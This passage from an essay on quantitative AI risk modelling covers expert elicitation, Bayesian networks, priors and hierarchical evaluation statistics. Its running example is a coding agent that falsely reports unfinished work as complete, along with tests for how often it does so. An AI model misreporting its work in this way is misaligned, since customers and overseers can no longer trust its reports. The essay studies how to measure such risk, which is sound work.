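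*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the five-week group experiment. Teams of up to eight analysts and a facilitator used BARD, while controls worked alone with other tools for probabilistic reasoning. The teams wrote better reports on all three problems. But the comparison can't separate the effect of BARD from the effect of working in a team, as Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge. Dropout was also higher in the control group. Of the 198 people who started in the BARD teams, 145 took part in all five weeks, compared with 23 of the 44 controls, and those who stayed may have been unusually able or keen.

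The larger limitation is how much these problems differ from a real risk model. The experimenters supplied the relevant facts and had marking schemes for the answers, but nobody has a marking scheme for how a coding agent comes to misreport its work. *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process* (Crawford, Bolger and colleagues, 2020) studies structure more directly. According to Nicholson and colleagues, it provides some evidence that even minimal Delphi-style interaction improves the graphs people draw. Nicholson and colleagues had not compared BARD's flexible procedure with traditional Delphi rounds or with open discussion, so it is unclear how much the anonymity and the private first attempt contribute.

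The procedure still seems worth following, because working alone first takes little effort and preserves differences that an open meeting might suppress. But the experiments don't justify much confidence in a graph just because a group produced it carefully.

### Keeping rival graphs

Experts may still disagree after discussion. BARD's facilitator can combine their work or adopt one person's. Nicholson and colleagues added a rating system after finding that discussion did not always produce a clear favourite. A "group" network may therefore be the single analyst's network that the others rated highest.

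Some disagreements disappear when people add a variable they had left implicit. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, an essay on forecasting catastrophes from AI, gives a toy example about whether anyone will build artificial general intelligence. One forecaster gives a 30% chance that it is feasible and an 80% chance that someone builds it if it is, for a total of 24%. Another agrees about feasibility but also considers whether anyone would have enough incentive to build it, and arrives at about 17%. Once incentive is in the graph, they can see that they need to discuss it instead of arguing over the final percentages.

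Voting on arrows is a poor way to settle the remaining disagreements, because the winning arrows can form a loop even when no expert's graph contains one. Suppose three experts consider customers' trust in the agent, how much customers check its work, and incidents. The first draws trust → checking → incidents, the second draws checking → incidents → trust, and the third draws incidents → trust → checking. Each arrow gets two votes out of three, and together the three arrows form a loop. The experts are probably describing different stages of one process, and using a separate variable for each time period would let them keep all three arrows without a loop.

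If experts disagree about facts that nobody has yet, it can be better to keep two or three graphs and calculate the answer under each. For the coding agent with two clean tests, the answers were 0.027 with independent errors and 0.077 with fully shared ones. Averaging them gives about 0.05, which happens to be the cut-off, and hides the fact that the decision depends on whether the errors are shared. Reporting both answers makes it clear that a test on long jobs is worth running. If the cut-off were 0.10, the developer could release the agent under either graph, and the experts would not need to resolve their disagreement.

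Jin and colleagues were in a similar position with their leaderboard data. Their two versions of the first capability fitted about equally well, and the team found it hard to argue that one made more sense. They published both, which was more informative than choosing one.

Each rival graph needs its own probabilities and its own review, so it only makes sense to keep those that could lead to different decisions. Keeping several graphs also lets a developer who wants to release the agent pick whichever one gives the lowest risk. To prevent this, the group should agree before the tests how it will use the graphs, for instance by requiring the agent to pass under all of them until new results favour one.

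### Drafts by AI models

Drawing a graph with experts takes weeks, which makes using a language model instead attractive. *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling* (Marx, 2026) describes a system for this, built at a weekend hackathon. An AI agent reads a report, here a US biodefence plan, and writes out chains of causes, each running from a source of risk through one to five steps to a harm. Because different chains often describe the same event in different words, the system finds pairs of similar labels and has a language model propose a shared one. A second call to the model scores the merger from 0 to 10, and the system accepts it if the score is at least 8 and the merger creates no loop in the graph.

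This is a quick way to get a long list of candidate variables, but similar wording is weak evidence that two variables are the same. In one of the original chains, a late surge in clinical cases leads to a spike in hospital admissions. The merged graph seems to combine these into one variable, "Increased hospital admissions", so it could no longer show that early treatment might keep patients out of hospital. Marx admits to having no expertise in biological risk and being unable to judge the quality of the chains, and advises against basing decisions on the results.

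Researchers can test AI-drafted graphs on problems where the correct graph is already known. *CausalBN-Bench* (2024) describes such a test for language models, using measures such as the F1 score, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. F1 gives every arrow the same weight, but in the coding agent's network, missing the common cause of the two tests would be much worse than adding an unnecessary arrow, because the missing cause could change the release decision.

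*Linear-LLM-SCM* (Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested a different skill by giving four language models finished graphs and asking for the coefficients, the numbers for how much each cause changes its effect. The seven graphs came from published work on subjects such as food security, household spending and share prices, and their coefficients were known. Each model did every graph 25 times at temperature zero, a setting meant to make its answers as repeatable as possible. The three larger models still gave inconsistent answers. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was more consistent but less accurate, and on one graph it produced no usable equations.

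Yamaoka and colleagues then added a false arrow to the household-spending graph, in four different places. In all four cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash and both Llama models became less accurate on the main measure of distance from the true coefficients. GPT-5.4 became more accurate on that measure each time, but in three cases it got worse at ranking causes by the size of their effect. Changing the units in another graph sometimes improved the answers, even though the science stayed the same. All four models are now behind the best available, so newer ones may do better. But if a developer has one model draw the graph and fill in the numbers, mistakes in the arrows are likely to affect the numbers.

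An AI draft is more useful as an extra sketch for the experts to examine. A language model can suggest common causes that they overlooked, and rejecting a bad suggestion takes them a minute or two. They should see the draft only after posting their own sketches, since seeing a finished graph can influence their judgment. Running the same model 25 times is not equivalent to consulting 25 independent experts, because an arrow that appears in every draft may just be the same mistake repeated.

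## Getting the probabilities from expert judgement

The coding agent's network still lacks *a* and *b*, the probabilities of an incident with and without the tendency, and the developer has to get them from people. Jackson and colleagues say one limit of Bayesian networks is that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from experts. Someone is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

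### A range first, then a best guess

To estimate *a*, it is better to ask experts a specific question, such as "Of 100 agents that have this tendency and go to business customers without a log check, how many would have at least one incident within 90 days?" If asked only "What is *a*?", each expert would imagine different customers, safeguards and periods. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) recommends asking for a count where possible, because people are less likely to misread a count than a bare probability.

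The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a version of the Delphi technique, grew out of Australian work on biosecurity. Each expert first works alone and gives four answers in a fixed order: the lowest plausible number, the highest plausible number, a best guess, and their confidence, usually between 50% and 100%, that the truth lies inside the range. Starting with the extremes makes people consider how the answer could be very low or very high before they settle on a best guess. Letting experts choose their own confidence level also seems to reduce overconfidence.

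One expert might answer 12, 36, 20 and 60%. Another might be 90% confident in a range, so the analyst rescales all the ranges to one level, often 80%, to make them comparable. For the first expert, that gives

lower limit = 20 − (20 − 12) × 80/60 ≈ 9

upper limit = 20 + (36 − 20) × 80/60 ≈ 41.

The facilitator then shows everyone's ranges under code names, and the experts discuss them to share evidence and find misread questions. They don't have to agree. Each expert then privately answers again, and the analyst averages the second-round answers. In an example from the guide, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. One very high answer raised the first-round average to 10.16, although everyone else had said 0.50 or less. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of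 0.14.

Hemming and colleagues suggest recruiting 10 to 20 experts, although adding experts beyond 6 to 12 helps little. They suggest asking at most 15 to 20 questions a day. They also advise withholding background data until the discussion, because experts tend to anchor on the first number they see.

### Which experts to trust

IDEA normally gives every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke's Classical Model (1991) instead weights experts by their results on a test. Besides the real questions, each expert answers seed questions whose answers the analyst already knows, giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. On 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert's 5th-to-95th percentile ranges should miss the true answer about twice, so an expert whose ranges miss it eight times is overconfident. The method multiplies each expert's calibration score by an informativeness score, which is higher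 for narrower ranges, and weights the expert by the product. Experts with very poor calibration can get zero weight.

If three experts estimate *a* at 0.10, 0.25 and 0.55, the equally weighted average is 0.30. If their weights were instead 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, based on their performance on the seed questions, the weighted average would be 0.19.

The evidence for performance weighting is fairly good. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke reanalysed 33 studies, setting weights from 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 on a score that combines calibration and informativeness. But the gain came from narrower ranges, and calibration on the held-back questions was worse than with equal weights. This matters for safety because a developer deciding whether to release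 an agent may prefer a range that is too wide to one that is too narrow.

Weighting can also make little difference. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) revisits a well-known study of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, in which the performance-weighted median for 2050 was close to the equally weighted one. Still, the usual alternative is to pick experts by reputation, and Hemming and colleagues report that age, experience, publications and peer recommendation are poor guides to who will judge well. Past performance on closely related questions is the best guide.

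For AI risk, closely related questions with known answers are hard to find. The coding agent's developer could ask experts how often particular models had misreported their work in a test whose results the experts had not seen. The answers would show how well each expert understands agents, but would not test their knowledge of how customers respond to a false report.

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts first judge privately, and a facilitator fits a distribution to each person's answers. The group then discusses the differences and agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. This gives the network the single distribution it needs and makes the experts address their differences. But the result depends heavily on the facilitator, and a reader who sees only the agreed distribution can't tell how much the experts'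 initial judgements differed. Since experts disagree so widely about AI, it seems safer to keep the individual answers, as IDEA does, and to add seed questions where suitable ones exist.

### Asking for fewer numbers

None of these methods works well if the experts have to answer too many questions. Suppose an incident can come from three faults: the tendency to report undone work as done, a habit of overlooking failed commands, and a faulty logging tool. The experts then have to fill in eight rows of the table for Incident, and with ten faults they would have to fill in 1,024.

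A noisy-OR gate fills in the whole table from one number per cause, the probability that this cause would produce an incident on its own. It assumes that each cause present has a separate, independent chance of doing so. An incident is then avoided only if every one of them fails to produce it:

P(incident) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × …

with one factor for each cause that is present. The leak is the probability of an incident when none of the listed causes is present. In this invented case the three probabilities are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

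| Reports undone work (0.30) | Overlooks failures (0.20) | Faulty logging tool (0.10) | P(incident), no leak | P(incident), leak of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0 | 0.02 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.50 | 0.51 |

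The experts supply four numbers instead of eight. With ten causes, they would supply 11 instead of 1,024. Omitting the leak hardly changes the last row, but it makes an incident impossible in the first row. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use this kind of gate for attackers who have several routes to a goal. They set the leak to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they have not listed every route.

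The independence assumption can fail. An agent that overlooks a failed command and also reports undone work may be worse than the table implies, because the customer gets no hint that anything went wrong. The developer could ask the experts about that row separately. A log check doesn't fit the gate, since it prevents incidents instead of causing them. Murray and colleagues also need a different gate when taking one route rules out the others. If two independent routes each have a 40% chance of success, an attacker who can try both succeeds 64% of the time, but one who must choose between them succeeds only 40% of the time.

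Noisy-OR suits yes/no causes. For variables on a scale such as low, medium and high, Fenton, Neil and Caballero proposed ranked nodes in 2007. For example, how carefully a customer checks the agent's work might depend on the customer's experience, available time and distrust of the agent. If all four variables have three levels, there are 27 combinations of causes, and each needs two probabilities, so without ranked nodes the experts would have to supply 54 numbers.

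A ranked node places the three levels on a line from 0 to 1, each covering a third of it. The effect then follows a bell curve, cut off at 0 and 1, whose centre is a weighted average of the causes. The experts only have to give the weights and the width of the curve. If experience, time and distrust have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a customer with high experience, little time and medium distrust has a centre of

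0.5 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.17 + 0.2 × 0.50 ≈ 0.57,

using the middle of each third. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the probabilities of low, medium and high care are about 12%, 58% and 30%. A weighted average lets a strong cause make up for a weak one, which may be wrong here, as an experienced customer with no time at all may check nothing. Ranked nodes can use a weighted minimum for such cases.

### Turning ranges into distributions

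To preserve the range in an expert's answer about a probability, analysts often fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. When both exceed 1, the curve peaks at (α − 1)/(α + β − 2), and its mean is α/(α + β). For the expert who gave a best guess of 20 in 100 and a rescaled range of 9 to 41, α = 3 and β = 9 fit well. That curve peaks at 0.20 and has 82% of its probability between 0.09 and 0.41. Its mean is higher, at 0.25, because the range extends further up than down, and the network uses the mean to calculate the overall probability of an incident.

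Quantities such as costs have no natural upper limit. The nonprofit SaferAI uses the PERT distribution for these in its cyber risk models, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe. PERT is a form of the beta distribution stretched between a minimum and a maximum, with

mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6.

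If an incident would most likely cost $50,000 but could cost anything from $10,000 to $600,000, the mean cost is $135,000. Murray and colleagues choose the curve's two endpoints so that it reproduces the expert's range at the stated confidence.

Both fits treat the best guess as the most likely value. Hemming and colleagues point out that IDEA doesn't define the term, so an expert could have meant the mean or the median instead. The analyst should agree on a definition with the experts before they answer.

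The analyst then has to combine the experts' estimates without losing their disagreement. Suppose an incident requires both that a customer believes a false report and that the skipped check would have caught a real fault. One expert gives these conditions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, which makes the probability of an incident 0.40. Another gives 0.2 and 0.1, which makes it 0.02. The average of these two results is 0.21. Averaging the experts' probabilities for each condition first gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which is lower and matches neither expert's view.

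SaferAI avoids this by simulating the network many times. In each run the program picks one expert at random and draws every uncertain number from that expert's distributions. The results for the two experts above would form separate clusters around 0.40 and 0.02, making their disagreement visible. If the program picked a new expert for each step, it would sometimes combine one expert's optimism with the other's pessimism, and the average would again be 0.15.

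### Asking experts about AI and hacking

SaferAI first tried this kind of elicitation in a small pilot. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. They showed experts five of these exercises, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts estimated the probability that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware if this was the hardest exercise its AI model could solve. They were told to assume that the group would have a 25% chance of success without AI.

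The answers rose to between 30% and 35% for the AI models of early 2025, and to between 40% and 65% for a model that could solve the hardest exercises. Of the 20 experts invited to give these estimates, seven answered every question, and Murray and colleagues then excluded two who had misunderstood the questions.

The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. Group A thought that an AI model able to solve such exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that the exercises were too tidy to reveal much about real malware. On the fourth exercise, the three remaining members of group A began at 55%, 40% and 60% and ended at 60%, 55% and 60%. The two in group B began at 35% and 32% and both ended at 33%. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from about 18 points to 25.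 If only one group had met, readers could easily have mistaken its near-agreement for evidence that its estimate was right.

The pilot also exposed gaps in the question. Experts asked how strong the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI model could solve the exercise reliably or only once. SaferAI's later method specifies that the model solves the exercise more than nine times in ten.

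The later study covered a whole ransomware scenario. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The scenario had ten uncertain factors, each at five levels of AI capability, so every expert made 50 estimates. They gave a range, a confidence level and a reason for each estimate, then revisited their estimates after a workshop. That is far more than Hemming and colleagues would ask for in a day, and the experts worked in their own time. To limit the work, SaferAI did not ask about any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI, since AI could add little to it.

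Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges the further they were from the group average, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation means that two experts who give equally wide ranges may not be equally uncertain, which is a problem for any method that turns ranges into distributions. It doesn't prove overconfidence, because a lone dissenter may have good evidence and the whole group may be wrong.

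The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and more so as the AI model became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 1. Some answers also appeared to be mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of capability.

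Reviewing finished estimates takes experts less time than producing them. SaferAI tested whether such a review catches errors by giving one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities and the reasons for them. It had deliberately falsified three of the probabilities, and the expert objected to all three. Other developers could copy this test with few resources, though a single reviewer who spots planted errors might still miss subtler ones.

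### Experts simulated by AI

SaferAI has nine cyber scenarios and needs thousands of estimates, so it also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five simulated cybersecurity experts. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts sometimes predicted that a more capable AI model would help attackers less than a weaker one, which makes no sense when the stronger model can do everything the weaker one can.

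Lorenz and Fritz reran both SaferAI studies with panels of five simulated experts on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. In the pilot, GPT-5.1's panel differed from human group A by 5.0 percentage points on average, whereas the two human groups differed by 16.6. In the ransomware study, both AI panels put the ransom far too low. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay about $550,000. Most of the simulated experts started from the product of these figures, $165,000, although the question was about the amount paid by victims who pay. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's panel came within 6% of the human median at every level. The product is 70% below the intended figure, which matches the largest gap in SaferAI's own comparison, so the same misreading may have affected that comparison too.

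This example is a good argument for AI panels because Lorenz and Fritz could trace the error through the recorded reasoning, fix the question and run the panel again, whereas a conventional three-round Delphi study takes three or four months. They also added recent observations to the briefing for the ice-sheet study, which lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates by 11% to 28%.

Their other evidence is encouraging but less relevant to risk models. Given other AI agents' scores on three hacking benchmarks, the two panels predicted a missing agent's score to within about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. This task has many similar cases to compare, unlike estimating the chance that a false work report leads to an incident. Even on this task, across all the AI models tried, the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

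A panel of simulated experts is also less varied than it looks. In the first round of the ransomware study, estimates from different roles played by the same AI model differed by 2.4 points on average, and estimates from the same role played by different AI models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts saw a summary of one another's views, these gaps fell to 0.5 and 4.4. Five roles played by one AI model are therefore closer to one expert than to five. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from the disagreement between AI models.

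Using AI models to supply estimates also risks circularity. SaferAI had an AI model rank one benchmark's exercises by difficulty, with a human expert checking a sample, and then had an AI model judge how dangerous it would be to solve them. A blind spot shared by both steps would not show up as disagreement between them. The problem is worse if the estimates come from the AI model being assessed or a closely related one, because an agent suspected of misreporting its work is an unreliable source on how much harm misreporting does. Agreement with human experts only partly resolves this, because nobody has checked the experts' estimates against outcomes either.

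Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi's AutoElicit (2024) asks a language model for priors for a simple statistical model, which then learns from real cases. They estimated that it saved more than six months of labelling when used to detect urinary infections from sensors in the homes of people with dementia. Real cases can correct a bad prior in AutoElicit, but no incident data will soon correct a bad estimate of *a*.

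For now, AI panels seem most useful for testing the wording of questions and for finding which numbers matter enough to take to human experts. If a developer puts the panels' estimates in the network, the estimates should come from several companies' models, and human experts should answer a sample of the same questions.

### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Human experts have a mixed record on AI. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical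 problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

The errors were smaller over shorter periods. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, the benchmark used for SaferAI's estimates, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

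These forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but that is not a reason to raise every estimate in a risk model. SaferAI asked its experts to judge the effects of a given level of capability, and forecasts of effects have a different record. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. A developer might therefore assume that capabilities will arrive sooner than the experts expect, but leave the experts' estimates of the resulting harm unchanged until there is evidence about those estimates.

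AI forecasters have become very good at ordinary questions. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and AIs, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But filling in a conditional probability table requires conditional forecasts, such as how likely an incident is if the agent has the tendency. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought that they had improved but were still behind the best human forecasters. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, just as people have. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave AI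 only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

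## Estimating a property from few test runs

Where a developer can run tests, it should use the results to correct the experts' estimates. So far the network has had only two states for the agent's tendency to report undone work as done, present and absent. A real tendency is a rate, the share of jobs on which the agent makes such a false report. Suppose the developer expects a rate of about 10%, gives the agent 20 jobs and finds no false reports. This result doesn't rule out a 10% rate, because an agent with that true rate would make no false reports in 20 independent jobs about 12% of the time.

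### The prior as a number of imagined runs

The beta distribution, which analysts fit to experts' ranges, also makes it easy to update a rate. Its parameter α works like a count of failures and β like a count of successes, so the analyst adds the real failures to α and the real successes to β. The prior's weight, α + β, is the number of imagined runs it stands for. The new mean is

(prior mean × prior weight + failures) / (prior weight + runs).

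If the developer's 10% estimate counts as 10 imagined runs, one of them a failure, 20 clean runs lower it to 1/30, or about 3.3%. If it counts as 100 imagined runs, ten of them failures, the same 20 clean runs lower it only to 10/120, or about 8.3%. The number of imagined runs also affects the network's yes/no variable. If "has the tendency" means a failure rate above 10%, its probability after the test is about 5% with 10 imagined runs and 24% with 100.

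The clean runs do little to show which weight is right. They had a 31% chance of happening under the lighter prior and a 15% chance under the heavier one, so they favour the lighter one by only about two to one. The developer therefore needs other evidence, and the best is usually how much similar agents have differed. Suppose extensive tests of five earlier agents found rates of 2%, 4%, 10%, 16% and 18%. The mean is 10% and the variance is 0.005. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance has a weight of

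0.10 × 0.90 / 0.005 − 1 = 17,

which gives an estimate of 4.6% after 20 clean runs.

Five agents give only a rough estimate of the prior weight, and an agent trained in a new way may not be comparable to them, which is a reason to choose a lower weight. It also helps to report the weight at which the decision would change. If the developer accepts a rate of up to 5%, 20 clean runs bring the estimate below that limit only if the prior weight is below 20. A rough estimate of 17 is too close to 20 to show whether the limit is met. Another 20 clean runs would raise that threshold from 20 to 40.

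Statisticians disagree about how much prior knowledge to include. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely and carries only as much weight as two runs. It warns that a more informative prior can narrow the error bars but bias the result if the prior is wrong. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) argues that a uniform prior is also often hard to justify, because evaluators usually know something about similar models and the difficulty of the test. For a release decision, it seems best to use a prior based on earlier agents and to publish the result under a uniform prior as well, so that readers can see how much of the reassurance comes from the new test.

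The same arithmetic works for tests with more than two outcomes. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses one imagined count for each grade. For the coding agent, the grades might be complete work, incomplete work honestly reported, and a false report. The paper also recommends adding runs until the interval narrows to a width the evaluator chose in advance.

### Why the usual error bars fail

Most published error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), according to which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. For a failure rate *p* in *n* runs, the usual 95% interval is

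*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With no failures in 20 runs, *p* is zero and the interval has zero width, as if the developer knew for certain that the agent never fails. With one failure, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, although a failure rate can't be negative.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known success rates and 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also did badly. Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval, a standard correction that needs no prior, both came close to 95%. For 20 runs with no failures, both methods give an upper limit of about 16% on the failure rate.

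The simulation favoured the Bayesian method somewhat, because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the prior assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones. Bayesian intervals are also easier to interpret, because the true rate has a 95% probability, given the prior, of being inside a 95% interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that people tend to misread ordinary confidence intervals in this way.

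Related questions make the problem worse. Suppose the 20 clean runs were five attempts at each of four jobs. If the agent always behaves the same way on a given job, the repeats add no evidence, and the developer effectively has only four runs. With a prior weight of 10, the estimate is then 1/14, or about 7.1%, instead of 3.3%. Clustered standard errors, a common correction, adjust the interval for related questions, but they also failed on small test sets in the simulations. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian model that gave each group of questions its own success rate was reliable at every test set size.

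How much repeats help depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Enough repeats can make the first figure very precise, but the second stays uncertain until the evaluator adds more questions. The coding agent's developer needs the second figure because customers will bring new jobs.

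An average score doesn't show whether failures come from particular questions or from chance. NIST gives the example of a table-reading task and a logical-fallacy task on which a set of language models averaged roughly 83%. Compared with the fallacy task, results on the table task varied less when the models repeated a question but more from one question to another. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates the same two sources of variation for agents.

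Whether an agent fails at random or consistently on certain jobs affects which safeguards will work. An agent that gives a false report at random on 5% of attempts has a 23% chance of giving at least one in five attempts at the same job. If it instead fails every time on one job in 20 and never on the others, the chance is 5% for a randomly chosen job. Running a job several times and comparing the reports could expose the random failures, but not the consistent ones.

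### Letting related tests inform one another

A developer with results for several kinds of job could estimate each rate separately, which leaves few runs for each, or combine all the results and lose the differences between jobs. A hierarchical model is a compromise that assumes the rates come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the results, and moves each estimated rate towards the common mean. Estimates based on few runs move furthest. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and the prior based on five earlier agents was a simple version of it done by hand.

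Suppose the developer runs 20 jobs of each of four kinds and finds eight false reports among the 80 jobs. The strength of the pooling is again measured in imagined runs.

| Kind of job | False reports in 20 runs | No pooling | Weight of 10 | Weight of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 0 | 0% | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| New features | 1 | 5% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| Data cleaning | 1 | 5% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| Security reviews | 6 | 30% | 23.3% | 13.3% |

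Light pooling improves on the implausible estimate of 0% for bug fixes and still shows security reviews as clearly worse than the rest. Heavy pooling almost hides this difference, even though it would matter a lot to a customer who only wants security reviews. The results favour a weight of 10 over a weight of 100, but only by about three to one, because four kinds of job provide little evidence of how much such kinds differ. If the developer had reason beforehand to expect trouble with security reviews, giving them their own mean would be better than pooling them with the others.

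HiBayES, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, fits models of this kind with more levels. Repeats belong to questions, questions to subdomains and subdomains to domains, and usually several AI models take the same tests. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on two coding benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks, each with 257 to 3,498 questions. In the statistical model, each AI model's average varies around an overall average, its coding and reasoning averages vary around its own average, and its benchmark scores vary around those. The averages and scores are modeled in log-odds, which keeps the resulting rates between 0 and 1.

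GPT-4o scored higher than Claude on the coding benchmark DS-1000, with a 95% interval of 47% to 53% against 34% to 40%. It also scored higher on the reasoning benchmark BoolQ, with 80% to 83% against 75% to 78%. Ordinary significance tests found the same two differences, which is unsurprising because each benchmark has at least 1,000 questions.

The benefit should be larger when data are scarce. Luettgau and colleagues also tested four AI models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for agents, with ten attempts at each task. On most tasks, the AI models either passed every time or failed every time. A version of the statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted these results better than one that did not. This version also estimated the effect of reasoning effort separately for each AI model and level of difficulty. More effort helped o3-mini at every level but helped o1 only on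 easy and medium tasks, a difference that a single shared effect would have hidden.

The default settings may not suit small samples, though. For several levels, the worked examples use a prior that puts the standard deviation between related groups at around 0.1 or less in log-odds. At a rate of 10%, a standard deviation of 0.1 in either direction covers only 9.1% to 10.9%. Thousands of benchmark questions can outweigh this prior, but with only 20 runs of each kind of job, the estimate for security reviews would stay close to 10%. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what results a prior implies before using it, which should catch this problem.

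Their rule calls two AI models equivalent when one model's interval lies inside the other's, which is also risky with few runs. Under a uniform prior, a model with no failures in 20 runs has a failure-rate interval from about 0% to 16%. That contains the interval for a model with 10 failures in 200 runs, which is about 3% to 9%, yet the less-tested model could be much better or much worse. It is safer to calculate the probability that the two failure rates differ by less than the smallest difference that matters.

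*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical Bayesian models with three simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. This stability is useful, but a strong prior can also produce it without making the estimate accurate.

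### Capabilities behind many benchmarks

Pooling treats all questions of one kind as equally informative. Item response theory also allows for their difficulty. In its common two-parameter form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the AI model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of success, and questions near that point are the most informative. If two questions have the same discrimination, one with an even chance of success gives about 25 times as much information about ability as one with a 99% chance. Twenty jobs that almost every agent reports honestly are therefore a poor test of honesty, however clean the result looks.

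Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted this model to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). When a program chose each question based on the previous answers, about ten questions were enough to estimate the full score on several of the benchmarks. This cut the cost by 97% to 99%.

Such short tests need good estimates for each question, which require many test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models into two halves and picked the 25 questions in the AdvBench benchmark with the highest discrimination in one half. Those questions kept 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half when the parameters had no priors, and 68% when they did. A developer who builds a short test without priors, using data from a few dozen models, could easily choose questions that looked informative only by chance.

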